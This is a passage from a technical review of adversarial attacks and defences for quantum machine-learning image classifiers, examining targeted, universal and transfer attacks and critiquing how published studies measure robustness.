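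In one example, the attacks made all four models misclassify a ⊢ as a plus. Every attack added a faint half-bar on the left, where a person would draw one to turn the symbol into a plus. The changes to the images were mostly confined to that area for the classical models, but included noise elsewhere for the quantum models. With amplitude encoding, the noise covered the whole image and the half-bar was hard to make out.

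This contradicts *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022), which concluded from attack patterns that quantum classifiers learn more meaningful features, while classical networks rely on informative but fragile details. Wendlinger and colleagues found the noisiest pattern in a model that used amplitude encoding, as the earlier study did. They also object that the earlier study didn't examine how training affects robustness.

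In their own experiments, the re-upload model was much less robust after 100 passes through the training data than after 20, although it already classified at least 99% of clean images correctly after 10. The model multiplies each pixel by a trainable weight before using it as a rotation angle. If further training raises a weight from 1 to 3, a pixel change of 0.1 rotates the qubit by 0.3 radians instead of 0.1. The amplitude-encoded model has no such weights, and training time had little effect on its attack patterns.

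### Random changes to rotation angles

*Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (Catak, Seo and Cali, 2025) reports that changing the encoded quantum state is a much weaker attack than changing the classical input. The model uses two qubits to sort points from two interlocking crescents into two classes. Each point's two features set the rotation angles of the two qubits.

PGD with a limit of 0.5 per feature, or half a standard deviation, reduced accuracy from 88% to about 71%. Changing the encoded state had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points across seven perturbation sizes, which is equivalent to less than one of the 100 test points.

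PGD followed the gradient, while the attack on the state added random noise to the rotation angles. This difference matters more than where the attacks act, because changing a feature in this model has the same effect as changing its rotation angle, apart from any scaling between them. An attacker who optimised the changes to the angles should therefore do as well as PGD. The experiment shows that crafted changes work better than random ones, but it doesn't show that quantum states are harder to attack than classical inputs.

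### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most common defence in these studies. It trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. Lu and colleagues write it as

minimise over θ: the average over all training images of [the maximum of L(U|ψ⟩, a; θ) over all U in Δ],

where θ stands for the circuit's trainable angles. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on the current model. The outer minimisation adjusts the angles to lower the loss that the attack produced. In practice, training repeats three steps:

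1. Choose a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image, using the model's current angles.
3. Change the angles slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Each update to the angles moves the decision boundary, so the attack has to be repeated throughout training. Image perturbations that caused errors before an update may stop working after it, and others may start to work.

Lu and colleagues attacked the images with three BIM steps of 0.05 and trained a ten-layer model on 20,000 clean images and their attacked versions. After 100 passes, accuracy was above 98% on both clean and attacked images. Training on attacked images worked noticeably better than training on images with random noise.

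It is unclear which digits this model classified. No two MNIST digits together have 20,000 images, which suggests the four-digit task. But the ordinary four-digit model reached only 92% with 40 layers, so 98% with ten layers looks more like the two-digit task. If the model had two classes, the result is not evidence about targeted attacks as a problem separate from untargeted ones.

The test used the same kind of attack as the training. Lu and colleagues caution that a model trained this way may do worse against a different attack. They also mention gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the images. An attack that relies on the model's gradient then fails, but one built using another model may still succeed.

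Catak and colleagues obtained much weaker results when they trained their two-qubit model on FGSM examples with a limit of 0.15 per feature. Accuracy on clean data fell from 88% to 87%. Their text reports gains of 2–5% under attack for limits between 0.15 and 0.25, but their table shows 84% for both models at 0.2. Every attacked point that fooled the original model also fooled the retrained one, so the defence had little clear benefit in this experiment.

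*Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* also found that adversarial training did little to improve quantum models' resistance to attacks built on classical networks, which was already strong. This doesn't show how much adversarial training helps against an attacker who has the quantum model's own gradients.

### The PennyLane retest

Wendlinger and Tscharke's example ends with a short demonstration of adversarial training. They add 20 attacked training images to the 200 clean ones and train for two more passes. When tested on the four attacked symbols from before, the retrained model classifies −, ⊢ and ⊣ correctly but still misclassifies the plus as ⊢.

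The four images come from an attack on the old model, so this test doesn't measure the retrained model's robustness. It shows only that three of the four perturbations no longer work. A fair test would run PGD again with the retrained model's gradients.

The printed code also never trains on the attacked images. It adds them to the end of the dataset, in positions 201 to 220, but draws its training batches from the first 200 positions. The "retraining" therefore consists of two more passes over clean images. The improvement on the three symbols must come from ordinary training, which moved the decision boundary enough to make the old attacks fail. Drawing batches from all 220 images would correct the mistake, but training would still use a fixed set of attacked images instead of generating new ones as the model changes.

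Wendlinger and Tscharke acknowledge that their method is very basic and may not work against another attack or a slightly different budget.

### Limiting the encoding weights

Wendlinger and colleagues tried a defence that limits the model's Lipschitz bound and doesn't use attacked images. The bound is a number L such that changing the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. If L is low, a small change to an image can't change the model's scores much.

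For the re-upload model, the bound depends on the encoding weights. Wendlinger and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the squares of these weights. A setting λ controls the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 means no penalty. The resulting bounds were:

| Model | After 20 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload, λ = 0 | 73.1 | 106.3 |
| Re-upload, λ = 0.1 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
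| Re-upload, λ = 0.2 | 13.5 | 11.8 |

The penalty also kept the bound from rising much with further training. After 20 passes, the classical models had bounds of 25.4 for the Fourier network and 20.2 for the convolutional one.

Even the lowest bound is too loose to guarantee a correct answer at the usual budget. Changing all 256 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 1.6. At that distance, a bound of 11.8 permits a change of up to 19 in a score that only ranges from −1 to 1. The bounds are useful for comparing models, but a high one doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

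Attack patterns on the penalised models were less noisy and looked more like the missing bar. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security*, a summary by two of the researchers, calls the gain in resistance significant. But the accuracy tests of the penalised models used transfer attacks from the Fourier network, so they don't show how well these models withstand PGD attacks that use the models' own gradients.

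### A quantum autoencoder

*Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* proposes cleaning an image before classification with an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In the quantum version, a circuit is trained to move the information about the image into a few qubits, leaving the others in |0⟩. The defence replaces those others with fresh qubits in |0⟩ and runs the circuit backwards. Since training uses only clean images, the compressed state should keep the usual features of a digit and lose some of the attacker's changes.

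With the 100-layer classifier, the autoencoder barely affected accuracy on clean digits, and it helped considerably against moderate attacks. The table shows accuracy under FGSM, with a classical autoencoder for comparison:

| Pixel limit | No defence | Classical autoencoder | Quantum autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| 0.10 | 18.2% | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.7% | 35.4% | 44.9% |
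| 0.30 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 21.8% |

The quantum autoencoder has only 120 trainable parameters, compared with 91,424 for the classical one. But the classical autoencoder did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. At a limit of 0.10, the same kind of classifier was 53.0% accurate with the classical autoencoder and 43.8% accurate with the quantum one. The original classical defence also trained its autoencoder on attacked images, but this comparison used only clean ones, so it may understate how well the classical method can work.

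The full defence adds a rejection rule. It computes a confidence score from how well the encoder compressed the image and how far the classifier's highest output exceeds the second highest. If the score is below a threshold, the system rejects the image as a possible attack. With this rule, the reported accuracy on digits at a limit of 0.30 rises from 21.8% to 78.1%.

That figure counts a rejection as correct whenever the classifier would have been wrong. Of the 8,000 attacked images:

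- The system accepted 494 and classified them correctly.
- It accepted 503 and misclassified them.
- It rejected 5,751 that the classifier had misclassified.
- It rejected 1,252 that the classifier had classified correctly.

Only 6% of the images therefore received a correct answer, and about half of the system's answers were wrong. A system that rejected every image would have scored 78.2% by the same measure. The reported accuracy rises from 55% to 78% as the pixel limit increases from 0.20 to 0.30 because the classifier makes more mistakes under the stronger attack and the system gets credit for rejecting them.

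Rejecting suspicious images can still be useful, for example if a person checks them afterwards. But separate counts of correct answers and accepted wrong answers are more informative than the combined figure.

The researchers also didn't adapt the attacks to the defence. They altered images to fool the classifier and then passed them through the autoencoder. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could include it in the gradient calculation and look for changes that still fool the classifier after reconstruction. The reported results therefore probably overstate the protection against such an attacker.

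### Targeted attacks on defended models

None of these studies tested a defence against a targeted attack. A defence that stopped every untargeted attack would also stop every targeted one, but these defences are all either imperfect or tested only against particular searches, so their results don't show how often a targeted attack would succeed.

Adversarial training could leave a model vulnerable to some attacks if the attacks used in training mostly lead to the same wrong class. With the four symbols, an untargeted search might mainly produce images that resemble a plus. The training data would then include few examples of a ⊢ changed towards a ⊣. Testing the trained model with attacks that target each wrong symbol would show whether this is a problem.

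The autoencoder's rejection rule might also work differently against a targeted attack. Under untargeted FGSM at a limit of 0.30, the average lead of the highest output fell from 0.198 to 0.051, which helped the system recognise attacked images. An attacker who kept pushing towards one class after crossing the decision boundary could increase that lead again. The encoder might still detect the altered image, because it also compressed attacked images less well. Testing this would require measuring how many images the system both accepts and assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

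## Simulations of targeted attacks that turn one digit into another

Most simulations of untargeted attacks count errors without recording which wrong class the model predicted. Lu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on their four-digit classifier.

### Four redirected digits

In the simulations, randomly chosen images of a 7, a 1, a 3 and a 9 were each attacked using the basic iterative method (BIM) with three steps of size 0.1. The classifier labeled the 7 as a 9, the 1 as a 3, the 3 as a 7 and the 9 as a 7, although the altered images look almost the same as the originals.

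In all four attacks, the attacker made the model output the chosen digit. But four digits allow twelve combinations of original and target, and these images cover only four. Two of the four are between 7 and 9, which have similar shapes and may be among the easier pairs. The demonstration would be stronger if the attacker could make the model classify the same image as each of the three wrong digits.

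### A 1 becomes a 3

Lu and colleagues followed one targeted attack step by step, in which BIM altered an image of a 1 to make a 40-layer classifier label it a 3. The classifier initially gave the 1 a probability of about 0.41. This probability fell during the attack while that of the 3 rose, and after about six steps the 3 was the more probable of the two. The loss on the label 3, which is the only loss the attack minimises, fell over the same steps. The loss on the label 1 rose from about 0.89 because some of the probability gained by the 3 came from the 1.

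The classifier gave the 1 a probability of only 0.41, while guessing evenly among four digits gives 0.25. The three wrong digits share the other 0.59, so at least one has a probability of almost 0.20. By the formula of Guan and colleagues, an attacker who can prepare any state needs an infidelity of at most 0.019 to cause some error in a noiseless circuit. If the classifier had given the 1 a probability of 0.90 and divided the rest evenly, the attacker would have needed an infidelity of 0.29. The example therefore shows how a targeted attack works, but not how well one works against a confident prediction. Lu and colleagues write that the classifier labelled the other four images with high confidence, but they don't give the probabilities.

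Another plot shows a functional attack, which only rotates each qubit separately, over 100 steps instead of about ten. The probabilities stay roughly between 0.2 and 0.35. The classifier was close to guessing throughout, so this example is even less informative about confident predictions.

### Four targets and two methods

Lu and colleagues then attacked the test images with each digit as the target. For this they used a ten-layer circuit, with either three BIM steps of 0.05 or one FGSM step of 0.03:

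| Target | Accuracy under BIM | Fidelity under BIM | Accuracy under FGSM | Fidelity under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 0.941 | 2.1% | 0.899 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.936 | 10.9% | 0.902 |
| 7 | 2.7% | 0.938 | 15.7% | 0.902 |
| 9 | 0.0% | 0.935 | 11.9% | 0.901 |

For targets 3, 7 and 9, BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM and changed the states less, so repeated steps were clearly better. For target 1, FGSM reduced accuracy more but changed the states more, so neither method was clearly better.

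The table doesn't show which digit is the easiest target. Targeting 9 gave the lowest accuracy under BIM but the second highest under FGSM. Each row probably also covers a different set of original digits, because the accuracies suggest that Lu and colleagues left out images of the target digit.

### Zero accuracy is not a perfect hit rate

Lu and colleagues conclude that they can make the classifier identify any image as a chosen digit. They base this on the table and on plots in which accuracy falls to zero while average fidelity stays above 0.85. But with four classes, some of the misclassified images could have been identified as a wrong digit other than the chosen one.

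The accuracies set upper limits on the hit rates but no useful lower limits. With the 7 as the target, for instance, the hit rate can't exceed 97.3% under BIM or 84.3% under FGSM. If the errors under BIM had been split evenly among the three wrong digits, only 32.4% of the images would have been classified as a 7.

The true hit rates were probably much higher than that, because every step raised the probability of the target. In the three-amplitude example, the attack aimed at C never made the model output B at any step. But this classifier can be unsure among several digits, as the image of the 1 shows, so a third digit could sometimes end up with the highest probability. A table of original digits against predicted digits would show how often the attacks reached their target. The targeted section of the published 2020 article has no such table and no hit rates, and it gives the same accuracies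 and fidelities as the January 2020 preprint.

### Which goal was easier?

It is tempting to compare these results with the untargeted attacks on four digits, but the settings were different:

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit layers | 40 | 10 |
| BIM | three steps of 0.1 | three steps of 0.05 |
| Fidelity under BIM | 0.943 | 0.935 to 0.941 |
| Accuracy under BIM | 23.7% | 0.0% to 6.6% |
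| FGSM | one step of 0.05 | one step of 0.03 |
| Fidelity under FGSM | 0.528 | 0.899 to 0.902 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 0.0% | 2.1% to 15.7% |

Under BIM, the targeted attacks appear to cause more errors than the untargeted attack at about the same fidelity. Under FGSM, the untargeted attack appears stronger, but it changes the states far more.

The number of layers could explain the BIM result. Deeper circuits resisted untargeted attacks better in Lu and colleagues' other tests, so the 40-layer circuit may have been harder to fool. The 23.7% figure may also include images of all four digits, while each targeted figure probably leaves out one digit.

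A fair comparison would use one circuit, the same correctly classified images and the same fidelity for both goals.

### One pattern for every image

In these attacks, the attacker computes a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is instead a single change meant to work on many images. Gong and Deng studied universal operations on quantum states, and Anil and colleagues later used their method QuGAP (Quantum Generative Adversarial Perturbation) to look for universal perturbations. One version, QuGAP-A, adds a fixed pattern p to the pixels before encoding, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the quantum state.

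The targeted version minimises

Σ L(x + p, t),

where the sum runs over the training images x and t is the target class. The untargeted version minimises

−Σ L(x + p, c),

where c is the correct class of each image. Anil and colleagues mention another option for untargeted attacks, which is to run the targeted version with the least likely class as the target. They cite earlier classical work in which both options performed similarly, and use the second formula in their experiments.

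In a two-class model, targeted and untargeted attacks on a single image always have the same goal, but their goals differ when the perturbation is universal. If the target is the class 1, a targeted attacker wants the model to classify every image of a 0 or a 1 as a 1. An untargeted attacker wants it to classify every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

### A strong enough pattern always works

Anil and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently strong pattern makes the model classify every image as it classifies the pattern alone. The proof applies to noiseless models with amplitude encoding. It relies on the encoder dividing the sum of image and pattern by its length, which leaves almost nothing of the image when the pattern is very strong.

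Take each image to have length 1, and let d be the number of amplitudes. Let Δ be the lead, in probability, of the pattern's most probable class over the runner-up when the model classifies the pattern alone. The argument has three steps:

1. After rescaling, the distance between the altered image and the pattern, also scaled to length 1, is at most about 1/‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the original length of the pattern.
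2. Moving a state by a distance s changes the probability of any class by at most d(s² + 2s).
3. The pattern's class stays ahead if twice this change is no more than Δ, because the leading class could lose that much while another class gains it.

Solving step 3 for the largest allowed distance gives s = √(1 + Δ/(2d)) − 1. The theorem then guarantees the result for every image if

‖p‖ ≥ 2 / (s√(4 − s²)).

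For a targeted attack, Anil and colleagues suggest using an image of the target class as the pattern and scaling it up. An attacker who wanted the model to classify every image as a 2 could overlay a very bright 2.

For a 256-pixel image, the pattern must be at least 1,000 times as long as the image, even if the model classifies the pattern with certainty. If Δ is 0.5 instead of 1, the required length doubles.

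Much of this comes from a loose step in the proof. The factor d in step 2 comes from an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix M⁽ᶜ⁾. But x†M⁽ᶜ⁾x is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 for any state, and neither can that eigenvalue. The bound of Guan and colleagues gives a much shorter sufficient length. The infidelity between the pattern and the altered image is at most 1/‖p‖², so the pattern's class wins whenever

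‖p‖ > √2 / (√p₁ − √p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities for the pattern alone. This length doesn't depend on the number of pixels. It is 1.41 for a pattern that the model classifies with certainty, and about 10 for one with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.25.

A single-qubit example in the appendix illustrates the difference. The inputs are points on a circle, and the correct class depends on whether their two coordinates have the same sign. The pattern added to them points to the middle of one quadrant. As the pattern gets longer, the rescaled points gather more closely around its direction. Once its length exceeds 1.41, every point lies within 45 degrees of that direction, and therefore in the same quadrant as the pattern. Anil and colleagues' theorem gives a guarantee only from a length of about 8.5.

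Even a pattern of length 1.41 isn't a small perturbation, because if it is at right angles to an image, the fidelity between the original and altered states is only 1/3. A second theorem covers weaker patterns but guarantees success only for images that closely resemble the pattern. With 256 pixels and a pattern half as long as the image, the overlap between the two must be at least 0.999998. The theorems therefore don't establish that a small universal perturbation exists. Anil and colleagues stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they look for weaker patterns by optimisation.

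### How the generator finds a pattern

QuGAP-A trains an ordinary neural network, called the generator, to produce the pattern. The training works as follows:

1. The generator turns a list of 256 random numbers into a 256-pixel pattern.
2. The attacker scales the pattern so that no pixel changes by more than the limit ε.
3. The attacker adds it to the training images, clips the pixels to the valid range and encodes the results.
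4. The quantum classifier computes its class probabilities, from which the attacker computes the targeted or untargeted loss.
5. The gradient of this loss updates the generator, while the classifier stays fixed.

The generator has three hidden layers of 512, 1,024 and 512 units and trains for ten passes through the data. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters or gradients to train the generator, but can then add the finished pattern to new images without using the classifier. Anil and colleagues call this a semi-white-box attack.

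The experiments used 16 by 16 images of digits and clothing. The four-class models had 20, 40 or 60 layers and reached about 94% accuracy on MNIST and 88% on Fashion-MNIST. The reported misclassification rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, is an average over ten patterns generated for each setting.

The pixel limits don't always keep the quantum state close to the original. Anil and colleagues show example images with a limit of 0.30. Brightening every black pixel by that much would reduce the fidelity with the original state to 0.67 for a digit with 40 white pixels and 0.31 for one with 10.

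### Targeted and untargeted patterns

For untargeted patterns, the misclassification rate rose with the pixel limit and levelled off near 50% for two classes and 75% for four. A model that assigns every image to one class has these error rates when the classes are equally large. The untargeted search therefore probably produced patterns that push every image into one class, which is in effect a targeted attack. With four classes, this can raise the total loss because the higher loss on three classes can outweigh the lower loss on the fourth.

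The targeted tests used the same settings. The attacks aimed for the digit 2 on a model that distinguishes the digits 0 to 3, and for trousers on one that distinguishes T-shirts, trousers, pullovers and dresses. Anil and colleagues describe these tests in a supplement, where they plot misclassification rates and call them "competitive" with the untargeted ones. They don't report how often the models predicted the target class.

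With a generous pixel limit, targeted and untargeted attacks should have similar misclassification rates. If the untargeted pattern makes the model assign every image to one class, and the targeted pattern makes it label every image a 2, both misclassify about 75% of the images. A targeted pattern with a higher rate would have to misclassify some real 2s, which is a drawback for the attacker. The results are consistent with successful targeted attacks, but a rate near 75% doesn't prove that the model labeled all the misclassified images as 2s. The experiment used only one target per dataset, so it also can't show how the difficulty varies between targets.

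### Universal changes to the quantum state

The second version, QuGAP-U, applies one quantum operation to every encoded state. The generator is now a quantum circuit, and its loss is

L(fool) + α(1 − F)²,

where L(fool) is the targeted or untargeted loss and F is the fidelity between the original and altered states. A larger α keeps the states closer together but makes the attack less effective.

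Anil and colleagues compared QuGAP-U with the BIM-based method of Gong and Deng, which uses a single layer of small rotations. They tested both on ten-layer, two-class models for the phases of a spin chain and for 8 by 8 images of digits. The table shows the misclassification rates when the average fidelity had to stay above a minimum:

| Minimum fidelity | Spin chain, BIM | Spin chain, QuGAP-U | Digits, BIM | QuGAP-U on digits |
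|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 6.4% | 54.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 13.4% | 54.9% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| 0.70 | 23.3% | 54.9% | 0.2% | 55.0% |

QuGAP-U was much stronger, but its circuit was also far more flexible, with 30 layers for the spin chain and 200 for the digits. No universal operation in this test fooled the digit classifier at a fidelity of 0.90.

In a separate simulation, Anil and colleagues optimised the whole operation without building it from gates. The misclassification rate on digits approached 100% as α fell, at much lower fidelities. If the two digit classes were about equally large, a perfectly successful universal attack aimed at one of them would have misclassified only about half of the images. An operation that misclassified nearly all of them must therefore have swapped the classes, which is the untargeted goal.

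Qiu (2023) tested only untargeted attacks in *Universal adversarial perturbations for multiple classification tasks with quantum classifiers*. A single pattern, used against a model trained on both handwritten digits and medical scans, reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 24.5% on the digits and from 92.0% to 32.5% on the scans, with fidelities of 0.84 and 0.76. The losses under attack were 0.73 and 0.70, close to the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 that results from giving two classes equal probability. If both tasks had two equally large classes, accuracies below 50% mean that the pattern caused errors in both directions. The 50% plateau that Anil and colleagues found would then not be a general limit for added patterns.

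### Later studies rarely report target hit rates

Few later simulations report how often an altered input reaches a chosen class. Many studies give an "attack success rate", but they usually count any misclassification as a success. Catak and colleagues, for example, report the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack, about 18% for their strongest attack. Their model has only two classes, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it are the same.

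*Quantum Patches* (2026) also counts any misclassification as a success. Its printed formula would always give zero, because it requires the model's prediction for an altered input to both match the true label and differ from it. The first condition was presumably meant to apply to the original input. *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* reports successful PGD examples for 840 of 1,000 training samples, but this count includes cases where the attack corrected a wrong prediction. *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025) defines targeted attacks but reports only accuracy under FGSM and PGD.

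*QShield* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, using models that combine a classical network with a quantum circuit. One attack acts on the step that joins the two parts and pushes MNIST images towards the class 0. It succeeded 17.4% to 55.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% to 86.2% for untargeted PGD with 100 steps. If success means reaching the class 0, theory predicts a lower rate for an ideal targeted attack than for an ideal untargeted one. If it means any error, the attack towards 0 caused fewer errors. In either case, the attacks differ in more than their goal, because only the targeted one was designed around the joining step.

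*QShield* also found that one untargeted search can miss many errors. An attack that maximised the cross-entropy loss fooled the classical network on every attacked image of class 0, but fooled the hybrid models on only 4.0% to 74.2% of them. In the worst case, the hybrid models' rate rose to between 59.6% and 99.6%. Comparing targeted and untargeted attacks using only the first search could therefore make untargeted attacks look harder than they are.

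Target hit rates are easier to find for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model responds to a hidden trigger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *HarmQ* that their trigger made models output the chosen class more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 90%. The models had learned the link between trigger and target during training, so this rate doesn't indicate how easily an attacker could redirect a model trained on clean data.

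## Tests of attacks made on a substitute model

An attacker who can't compute a quantum classifier's gradients can use another model to make altered images that may also fool the classifier. Published tests of these transfer attacks appear to conflict, and they measure untargeted success.

### How a transfer test works

Razavi-Far and colleagues describe how someone could attack a quantum classifier that a company offers as a cloud service:

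1. Submit inputs to the service and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a classical network, the substitute, to give the same labels.
3. Run PGD on the substitute to raise its loss on each image's correct label.
4. Submit the altered images to the quantum classifier.

Querying the target less takes fewer resources but can make the substitute a less accurate copy. In *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026), the attacker can't query the target, so it trains the substitute on data from the same distribution. Most of the tests below resemble this second design. The experimenters train both models on the same kind of images, attack one, and compare how much accuracy each loses.

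### Classical attacks on a quantum digit classifier

Lu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a simpler feedforward network on MNIST. They attacked each with FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that carries part of each step's direction into the next. They then gave the altered images to their quantum classifier, which was about 92% accurate on clean images:

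| Substitute | Attack | Substitute's accuracy | Quantum classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | BIM, 50 steps of 0.01 | 0.7% | 66.4% |
| Convolutional | FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 0.6% | 51.6% |
| Convolutional | MIM, 10 steps of 0.06 | 0.7% | 62.3% |
| Feedforward | BIM, 50 steps of 0.01 | 0.6% | 68.1% |
| Feedforward | FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 1.0% | 56.8% |
| Feedforward | MIM, 10 steps of 0.06 | 0.8% | 59.9% |

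(The paper prints 0.07% for the first entry, but the drop it reports for the same attack implies 0.7%.)

All six attacks almost completely defeated the substitute, but FGSM did the most damage to the quantum classifier. This may be because repeated steps fit the change too closely to the substitute. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern among 18 classical networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The iterative version of FGSM transferred better between those networks when it used fewer iterations.

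### An accuracy drop is not a transfer rate

Images altered with MIM to fool the substitute convolutional network lowered the quantum classifier's accuracy by 29.7 percentage points. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that "roughly" 29.7% of the altered images transferred. But *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) defines the untargeted transfer rate as the share of examples that fool the second model among those that fool the first. Nearly all of the altered images fooled the substitute, and the quantum classifier misclassified 37.7% of them, so the rate by this definition is about 38%.

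That figure includes images that the quantum classifier already misclassified before the attack. Of the 92% of images it initially classified correctly, it misclassified at least 32% after the attack. The share could be as high as 41%, because the alterations may also have corrected some earlier mistakes, and each correction offsets a new error in the accuracy figure.

A bigger problem is that a large change can cause errors just by being large. For a digit with 40 white pixels, brightening the black background by 0.3, the size of the FGSM step, lowers the fidelity to 0.67. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (Nakhl, West and Usman, 2026) reports that random changes to the amplitudes hardly affected a deep MNIST classifier until fidelity fell below about 60%. This suggests that size alone doesn't explain the drops Lu and colleagues found, but the two studies used different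 models. Testing random-sign changes of the same size on Lu and colleagues' classifier would settle the question.

### Quantum classifiers that resisted

*Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* reached a more optimistic conclusion after testing amplitude-encoded classifiers on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on two tasks with colour photographs (telling ships from trucks, and deciding whether a person has black hair). For each dataset, the researchers used PGD on a small convolutional network to alter 250 test images, then gave the images to both ResNet18 (a larger classical network) and a 200-layer quantum classifier. ResNet18's accuracy fell quickly, while the quantum classifier kept reasonable accuracy even when the attack could change each pixel by more than 0.2. FGSM and AutoAttack gave similar results.

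In the other direction, images altered to fool the 200-layer quantum classifier also fooled both classical networks. The paper attributes both results to the features each kind of model learns. Changes to meaningful features, such as filling the gap between trouser legs, can fool any model, while changes to the fragile details that classical networks rely on have little effect on the quantum classifier. The paper describes this resistance as a possible new kind of quantum advantage.

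One-way transfer also occurs between classical models. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that adversarial images made on VGG 16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but not the other way round.

The benchmark also used the 200-layer quantum classifier as a substitute for a 500-layer one. Attacks transferred, as Lu and colleagues had expected of quantum substitutes, but less well than between the two classical networks. The paper suggests that transfer may have been weaker because the two circuits share a design. A shared design would normally help an attack transfer. In the ImageNet study, transfer rates were close to 100% between versions of the same classical architecture with different depths.

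Two other studies of classical attacks on quantum models disagree with each other:

- *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) found that FGSM examples from a classical network had little effect on its quantum model for multi-class MNIST, even when the changes were large.
- *RobQuNNs* (2024) found strong transfer in both directions between a convolutional network and "quanvolutional" networks, which use small quantum circuits as image filters. Such networks usually pass the filtered image to classical layers, which may share weaknesses with an ordinary network.

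Anil and colleagues used a convolutional network to make ten universal perturbations for each task, then added them to images given to quantum classifiers. They report "very limited transferability, if at all", especially on clothing images, and conclude that an attacker needs a method designed for quantum classifiers. Nowmi and colleagues describe universal perturbations that work across different quantum architectures, but they use them as triggers in poisoned training data, so this isn't evidence about models trained on clean data.

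### Transfer in both directions

Wendlinger and colleagues tested the claim that quantum models resist classical attacks. They altered symbol images to fool each of their four models, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and tested each set of images on the other three models. The images altered to fool the classical Fourier network lowered the accuracy of the re-upload quantum model by 50 percentage points. Attacks transferred much better among the Fourier, convolutional and re-upload models than to or from the amplitude-encoded one.

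The amplitude-encoded model resisted attacks made on classical networks, as in the benchmark. But attacks made on the amplitude-encoded model also failed to fool the classical networks, which contradicts the benchmark's finding that quantum attacks transfer well. The two studies used different images and circuits of very different depths, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

Training also affected transfer. Penalizing large encoding weights during training made the re-upload model lose less accuracy to attacks built on the Fourier network. It also made the re-upload model a better substitute, because attacks built on it fooled the Fourier network more often. Without the penalty, training for 100 passes instead of 20 made the re-upload model easier to fool and less useful as a substitute.

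The Fourier network approximates the re-upload model, so strong transfer of attacks between them is less surprising than transfer from an unrelated network would be. But an attacker can choose a similar substitute, so a test that uses only a standard convolutional network may overstate how well a quantum model would resist a better-informed attacker.

Nakhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Some of their classifiers use a shallow circuit to encode each image only approximately, with a target fidelity of 60%. These resisted PGD examples from a convolutional network better than classifiers with exact encoding did. It remains open whether the benefit survives if the attacker has a quantum device or knows the encoding method. Their plots also compare the quantum classifiers with the convolutional network, which is at a disadvantage because the attacker targeted it directly. The benchmark's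 comparison with ResNet18 is fairer because both models face a transferred attack.

### Size, encoding or type of attack?

The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Lu and colleagues conclude that the quantum classifier is vulnerable by comparing its accuracy under attack with its accuracy on clean images, whereas the benchmark concludes that it is robust by comparing it with classical networks under the same attack. The FGSM result of 51.6% supports either description, since the quantum classifier lost 40 percentage points while the convolutional network lost 98.

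Perturbation size probably explains some of the remaining difference in results. An amplitude-encoded model could withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1, the limit Wendlinger and colleagues used, and still fail under the larger changes Lu and colleagues used. But perturbation size can't explain why the re-upload model failed at 0.1 when the amplitude-encoded model didn't.

That difference most likely comes from the encoding, because the images and the attack were the same for both models. Only the re-upload model has trainable encoding weights, which can amplify a small pixel change. But amplitude encoding doesn't make a model immune, since the digit classifier that lost up to 40 points also used it.

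The type of attack also matters. A universal pattern has to work on many images as well as on a new model, so the failure that Anil and colleagues found doesn't contradict the successful transfer of changes made for individual images. Khatun and Usman also point out that the benchmark and the study by Lu and colleagues use different datasets, numbers of classes and attack methods. An experiment that varied the pixel limit, encoding and type of attack separately on the same images could show how much each affects transfer.

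### Does the attacker's chosen label transfer?

An untargeted attack transfers if the second model makes any error. A targeted attack transfers only if the second model outputs the wrong class the attacker chose for the first. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* measures targeted transfer as the share of targeted examples successful on the first model that also reach the target class on the second. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) explains that an example still counts as untargeted transfer if the second model assigns it to a class that is neither the correct one nor the target.

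Suppose an attacker alters images of the digit 1 so that a substitute model labels 90 of them as 3s. A quantum classifier then labels 30 of those 90 as 3s, 24 as 7s or 9s, and 36 correctly as 1s. The untargeted transfer rate is 60%, but the targeted rate is 33%.

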